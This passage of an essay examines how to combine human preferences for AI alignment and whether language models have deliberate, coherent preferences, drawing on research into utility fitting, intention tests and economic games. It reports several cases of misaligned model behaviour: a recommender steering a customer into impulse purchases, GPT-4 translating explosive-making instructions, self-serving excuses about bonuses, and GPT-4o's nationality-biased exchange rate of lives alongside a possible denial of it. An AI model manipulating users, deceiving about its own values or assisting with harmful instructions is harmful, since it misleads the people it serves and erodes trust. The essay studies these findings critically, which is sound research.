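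Even a correct sum can be a bad way to decide. If an action is worth 0.2 to each of nine people and −1 to a tenth, the total is 0.8, so a rule that follows the sum would approve it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss rules that give more weight to those whom a decision could harm most, or all the weight to the person with the strongest objection, which would let the tenth person block the action. They also point out that people can choose a rule for combining answers because of its results, without believing that it defines what is right. As well as using a sum, the mental-health experiment required an objective to have enough support in every demographic group.

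A total can also hide a conflict. If half of a town scores a new airport 1 and the other half scores it −1, the total is 0, the same as if nobody cared. This partly supports Aviv Ovadya's worry that "the will of humanity" sounds like a single set of goals. He also feared that calling the result a "signal" might suggest that it is enough on its own, even if it comes mainly from polls and lacks the context of a democratic process. Yet he agreed with the main aim of the 2023 paper and thought that a public record of what people deeply want would be a valuable input to collective decisions.

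### Measuring conflict

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) instead measures conflict directly, defining misalignment as the probability that two randomly chosen agents have incompatible goals. This probability is about one half in the divided town and 0 in the indifferent town.

Goals can also conflict to a degree, from 0 to 1. A conflict between two agents' goals counts for more if the issue is important to both, so the measure multiplies the degree of conflict by the square root of the product of the weights they give the issue.

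In one example, the agents are a customer, a shop and the shop's recommender system. Late at night, the system steers the customer towards holiday decorations she does not need. She wants to avoid impulse buying, the shop wants to clear its stock, and the system aims for the largest possible bill:

| Pair | Conflict | Importance to each | Conflict weighted by importance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Customer and shop | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.32 |
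| Customer and system | 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Shop and system | 0.3 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.25 |

The last column averages 0.42. For groceries, where all three have fairly compatible goals, the score is 0.09. The average over the two areas is 0.26.

Kierans and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the method, so the results show only that it behaves sensibly. Unlike an alignment score, the method shows who conflicts with whom, and about what. But it can't be used to choose an action, because it doesn't measure whether an agent's actions turn out well or badly. It also leaves out power, so the score would be the same if the customer could switch off the recommendations with one click. And it ignores how different goals can help each other, as when a customer's wish for a bargain helps the shop clear its stock.

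### Getting what one wills and bringing it about

An alignment score for an outcome is the same whoever caused the outcome. In one town, the residents vote for trees by the river and the council plants them. In another, the residents also want trees, and the mayor plants some because he likes trees, without asking anyone. The trees score 1 in both towns. The difference appears only when the residents want something else:

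| How the town decides | Score if residents want trees | Score if residents want a bus |
|---|---:|---:|
| The council follows the vote | 1 | 1 |
| The mayor always plants trees | 1 | −1 |

The residents of the second town were lucky. They got what they willed, but they had no control over it.

An outcome can depend on people's wills even when they don't bring it about. An AI system might work out from Ana's messages whether she wants trees or a bus, and provide it before she has done anything. She gets what she wills, and would have got something else if she had willed it. But if the system's predictions get worse or its owner gives it other aims, she may have no vote to correct it.

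The difference between matching people's will and being under their control matters for the argument of Konya and colleagues, who start from the belief that humanity should choose its own future. They suggest that the will of humanity may be the only target for powerful systems that is sure to preserve that ability. But matching that will would not be enough if people could no longer change what the systems do. The energy measure also blurs the difference, because it is supposed to count power used in accordance with human will, but its fractions depend on how democratic each country is, which is evidence of how much control people have.

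A score can include control if people care about it. Ana might give a high value to "Residents decide what happens by the river", and the separate term for values could then favour actions that leave the decision to them. But this value is only one item among many, so a popular enough plan for trees could still outweigh it.

People can also control a decision and still not get what they will. If Alice were the patient and chose the treatment herself, she would lower her chance of recovery from 50 to 40 per cent. The corrected score of −0.2 gives a doctor a good reason to tell her so. If she still insists, the doctor may have to ask how much she wants to make the decision herself, because that determines whether refusing her would serve her will.

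## Do language models have deliberate preferences about the future?

Konya and colleagues did not need to know what GPT-4o itself preferred when they used it to score replies against the public's objectives. Other researchers have asked what language models prefer. Language models are programs trained to predict text, and developers usually train them further to follow instructions. If someone describes two futures to such a model and tells it to pick one, it will normally do so.

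To count as a will, the preferences behind these answers would have to meet the same three conditions as a person's:

| Condition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| They result from deliberation | The model's choice changes when its reasoning about consequences changes | It makes the same choice whatever its reasoning contains |
| They are about the future | It picks the same outcome however the question describes it | Its choice follows the wording or the order of the options |
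| They determine what it does | Its preferences predict how it acts in other tasks | It ranks outcomes firmly but acts the same way whichever is at stake |

Meeting the three conditions doesn't require consciousness, so a model could meet them all without feeling anything. A newborn baby presumably meets none of them, even though it feels hunger.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The list included "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The models had to answer with only the letter A or B. In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes. The list has 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only some, concentrating on pairs that looked close from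 the earlier answers.

They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. In their method, the utility of an outcome varies at random around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time. If the averages are equal, it should pick each half the time.

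A utility function fitted in this way predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cyclical preferences like the stamp collector's. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices formed a cycle in less than 1 per cent. Their preferences between lotteries also came closer to expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

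Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and that these become more coherent as models grow. Their results support the claim about coherence but are weaker evidence that the values belong to the model. In another analysis, they had a single model answer as various American politicians. The correlation between utilities was 0.98 for its versions of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. A model that can express one set of preferences as Sanders and another as Trump may be expressing a third when it answers as a helpful assistant. The outcome "You receive a kayak" makes this more plausible, since it is hard to see what future it describes for a program that has no use for a kayak. Still, developers train models to stay in the assistant role, so the preferences that go with that role could matter a great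 deal in practice.

The method also can't distinguish indifference from having no ranking. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference, and their utility functions fit better when they counted such answers as a tie. But the woman who could not rank Lisbon against staying near her father might also have said "A" every time, to get the question over with. Adding $10 to one of the outcomes would help to tell the two cases apart, since an indifferent model should then choose that outcome in both orders.

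### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' utilities depended on how the questions were asked. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options, and placed the questions among pages of software code. For the two models they report, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, each model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. This is fairly good evidence that these models were responding to the outcomes rather than the wording.

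Other researchers have found models' choices less consistent. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) cites studies from 2026 in which choices varied with the order of the options and the method of asking. It also cites Khurram Yamin and colleagues' work on the beliefs models report, as evidence that a model's answers do not always predict what it does next.

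Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the general principles that models endorsed with their choices in particular situations. They wrote 23 general questions, put each one in ten different ways, and then described situations in which the principle should settle the answer. They measured the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often it followed it, so a model that endorsed a principle 90 per cent of the time and followed it 50 per cent of the time would score 0.4. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.371 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.355. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it declined to take a side on most of the general questions.

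Gu and colleagues say that a minor change in the format of a question can often reverse a model's choice, but some of their changes were not minor. GPT agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one pedestrian to save five people, but not into two. Someone who counts only lives should swerve both times, but hitting two pedestrians has different stakes, so GPT may have had a more complicated view than its yes or no could express. In another case, the general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, which called for a prediction about people rather than a preference.

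GPT's answers to another pair of questions are harder to explain away. GPT had agreed that employees should be paid according to what they contribute. The researchers then described a colleague who contributed 5 per cent less than others and insisted on equal bonuses. GPT answered that the colleague wanted to maximise his pay. When the researchers instead described GPT as the one who contributed less, it answered that performance is hard to measure. People make similar excuses for themselves, and a model trained on what people write may have learned to do the same.

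### Working for a preferred outcome

A model's preferences could be steady but affect only its answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by giving models a reason to work hard. They first fitted utilities for seven models, covering policies, the lives of people of different religions or nationalities, and the lives of animals of different species. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices.

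Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each model was told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the instructions and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

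Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could do better, since urging them to make an effort produced work that won 76.8 per cent of the time. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, with a win rate of 61.2 per cent.

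Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that an outcome will motivate a model. Their result is convincing for effort on writing tasks. But a conscientious translator might work equally well whichever charity benefited and still care which one it was, or she might doubt that the sponsor existed. Sufficiently bad consequences did make a difference. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' work beat work with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time, even excluding outright refusals. The researchers chose the harmful causes without using the models' own rankings, so this doesn't show that the fitted utilities were responsible.

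Zhou and Ackerman report that Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while the effects of those preferences on how well the models did tasks were mixed or absent. If so, a model's preferences can guide what it recommends or agrees to do without making it try harder.

### Three games and fifteen tests

Abels and colleagues studied decisions in which a model's aims conflict. They tested three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, in three games. In each round, the model and a scripted partner each received ten tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. The model's instructions included the rule its partner would follow.

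- In the public goods game, a token contributed to a common fund returned less than a token to the contributor but raised the two players' total.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players might lose part of what they had kept if their joint contributions were too small.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the players drew on a shared stock that could collapse if they took too much.

The players' choices also produced a benefit or harm to the environment, measured in separate units. If X is what the model earns, Y is what its partner earns, and E is the environmental outcome, its utility is

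U = {m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE} / 10

The weights m, q and e measure how much the model cares about money, equality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. A negative q means that the model prefers unequal earnings. The number a is the share of the model's concern for money that applies to its partner's earnings.

Suppose it is the last round of a public goods game, and the model cares only about money, its own or its partner's. A token it contributes returns 0.4 to itself and 0.8 to its partner. Contributing the token changes its utility by

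[(1 − a) × −0.6 + a × 0.8] / 10

which is 0.01 if a is 0.5 and −0.06 if a is 0. It should therefore contribute everything if it cares equally about both players, and nothing if it cares only about itself.

A model that keeps its tokens need not be selfish, however. In a longer game it may have failed to think ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated a second set of numbers along with the preferences. These describe how reliably the model picks the better action, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, whether it tends to repeat itself, and how often it chooses at random. The probability of an action is

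P = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(all rounds) + ω × P(one round)] + ε / 11

where ε is the chance of a random choice among the eleven numbers, ω is the chance of looking only one round ahead, and the other two terms are the probabilities of the action under each kind of planning. This is the separation of planner from reward that Armstrong and Mindermann showed behaviour alone can't provide. It is possible here only because the researchers assume a particular form for both, and they accept that other separations might fit as well.

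The models also took 15 tests, ten established and five new, of the kind economists use to measure preferences. In some, a model divided money between itself and a passive recipient, and in others it could give up money for an environmental cause.

According to the tests, all three models cared about as much for the other person's money as for their own, and they gave the environment a high weight. But in every game, their concern for their partner's earnings was close to zero, and they gave the environment less weight than in the tests. For every model in every game, the preference weights fitted to the tests also predicted that the model would take less money in the final round than it did. Poor planning can't explain this gap, because in a final round there is nothing left to plan for.

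The tests may still have measured something. An environmental unit in a game is more abstract than a donation to a named cause, so it might be reasonable to give it less weight. People, too, can be generous to a stranger and then try to beat the same stranger at cards. But anyone who used the tests to predict how these models would share a resource would have overestimated their generosity.

The researchers then gave the models 24 personas, each with written instructions about what to care about. One persona had no priorities at all, which left 23 whose intended weights could be compared with the estimates:

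| Where the weights came from | Correlation between intended and estimated weights | Average environmental weight when the intended weight was 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Public goods game | 0.89 | 0.879 |
| Collective-risk dilemma | 0.92 | 0.985 |
| Common-pool resource dilemma | 0.87 | 0.423 |
| The 15 tests | 0.83 | 0.945 |

The models distinguished broad priorities better than small differences between them. In the games, personas meant to give money a weight of one third gave it an average weight of 0.471, almost the same as the 0.484 for personas meant to give it a weight of one half.

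Abels and colleagues used numbers fitted to one game to predict a model's choices in another, without adjusting them. They compared these predictions with those of a benchmark that used the persona's intended weights and assumed perfect planning. The predictions from the transferred numbers were generally about as accurate as the benchmark's or more accurate. They were more accurate in every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma and slightly less accurate in a few other transfers, such as Muse's from the common-pool game to the public goods game.

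This is some evidence of preferences that carry over from one situation to another. But the transfer included the numbers for planning and error as well as the preferences, so it may have succeeded partly because the models made the same mistakes in each game. The personas' instructions were also the same in every game, so the models may have been consistent mainly because they were following the same instructions. Without a persona, the models showed the same lack of concern for their partner in all three games, but the weight they gave the environment varied.

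### What was the action for?

Zhou and Ackerman changed the outcome that depended on a model's work and checked whether the work changed. Causal tests of intention use the same idea to find out why an agent acted. "Intention" here means the purpose of an action, which need not involve a commitment that guides later plans. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose, roughly, that an agent intends an effect if the agent would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that effect.

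The patient at the dentist shows how the test works. The table uses the same utilities for her as before, and adds one of −2 for being in pain without getting the filling. It compares her options when something is guaranteed to happen even if she stays at home:

| | Nothing guaranteed | Tooth mended anyway | Pain anyway |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Go to the dentist | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Stay at home | 2 | 10 | −2 |

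A woman going to the dentist would stay at home if her tooth were going to be fixed anyway, so fixing it is her purpose in going. She would still go if she were going to be in pain anyway, so the pain is a side effect.

The simple test fails when someone has two reasons to act and either would be enough. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would have planted it even if Rufus had been certain to die of a heart attack, because it would still kill Sibella, and he would have planted it to kill Rufus if Sibella's death had been certain. The test therefore implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of effects that would remove his reason to act if all of them were guaranteed to happen anyway, and in this case that set contains both deaths.

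What an agent intends also depends on which alternative it had. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative was not working, but only to impress her if it was another job that paid the same and would have pleased his parents. This example fits Peet's view that intentions always involve an alternative.

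In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) revised the definition of intention and applied it to AI systems. Under one of the earlier definitions, an agent could intend something it had no influence over. For example, an app that recommends videos could intend its user to "watch" by falling asleep with the app running. Under the revised definition, an agent can intend an effect only if it believes its decision causes that effect.

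Ward and colleagues also give a version that doesn't require knowing an agent's utilities. An observer guarantees an effect and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions give the same answer if the agent always does what is best for it, whatever anyone changes in its surroundings, and departs from an alternative only when it gains by doing so.

They used it to interpret experiments with a video game called CoinRun, in which a program had learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where there was always a coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it ran past the coin to the end of the level, so collecting the coin had not been its purpose. A program trained with coins in many places did change course to get the coin.

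Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4. They instructed it to get a user to say "banana", and it began dropping hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana without prompting but carried on when the user mentioned an apple, which shows that it was not just reacting to any change in the conversation.

In another conversation, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English. When the user named the explosive and added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the name may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or give more weight to avoiding harm. An observer could check by naming the explosive without saying that the user already knew how to make it. If GPT-4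 still refused, the name alone would be enough to explain the change.

These conversations are demonstrations, so they do not measure how often GPT-4 has such purposes. The behavioural test is also easy to pass. A thermostat turns off the heating if the room is going to be warm anyway, so by this test it intends to warm the room. Passing is therefore evidence that an effect guides what a system does, but not that the system has deliberated.

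### Snap answers

Mazeika and colleagues let the models reply with only one letter, so the models could not deliberate in writing. From GPT-4o's answers, the researchers calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly, and they think the calculation reveals values that this denial would hide.

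If GPT-4o were a person, one might say the opposite. The exchange rate comes from many snap judgments, while the denial could be what GPT-4o concludes when it considers the question. In that case, the denial would count as part of its will by definition, and the exchange rate would not. But the denial could also be a phrase that GPT-4o learned in training and repeats without considering the question. Researchers could test this by showing GPT-4o the exchange rate its answers imply and letting it revise those answers, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with their subjects. If it revised them and then acted on the new ranking in other tasks, there would be more reason to call the new ranking its will.

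A model's own account of its reasons is not enough to show that its preferences are deliberate. Gu and colleagues asked GPT to choose a partner for Peter, and it chose the more attractive candidate. For Kate, who had the same looks and income as Peter, it chose the candidate who earned more. GPT said Kate would want someone compatible and reliable, but didn't mention that she was a woman, the only relevant difference between her and Peter. Because GPT gave this explanation after choosing, the result shows that it can explain a choice poorly, but not that reasoning beforehand would have had no effect.

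One result from Mazeika and colleagues comes closer to showing deliberation. In 20 short scenarios, larger models valued an intermediate step, such as working hard for a promotion, roughly in line with how likely it was to lead to a good result. Weighing consequences would produce that pattern, but so would having read many times that hard work is worthwhile. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher could let a model reason in writing, alter what it wrote about each option's consequences, and see whether its choice changes to match. Without such evidence, the one-letter answers show at most that a model has preferences, not that it has a will.
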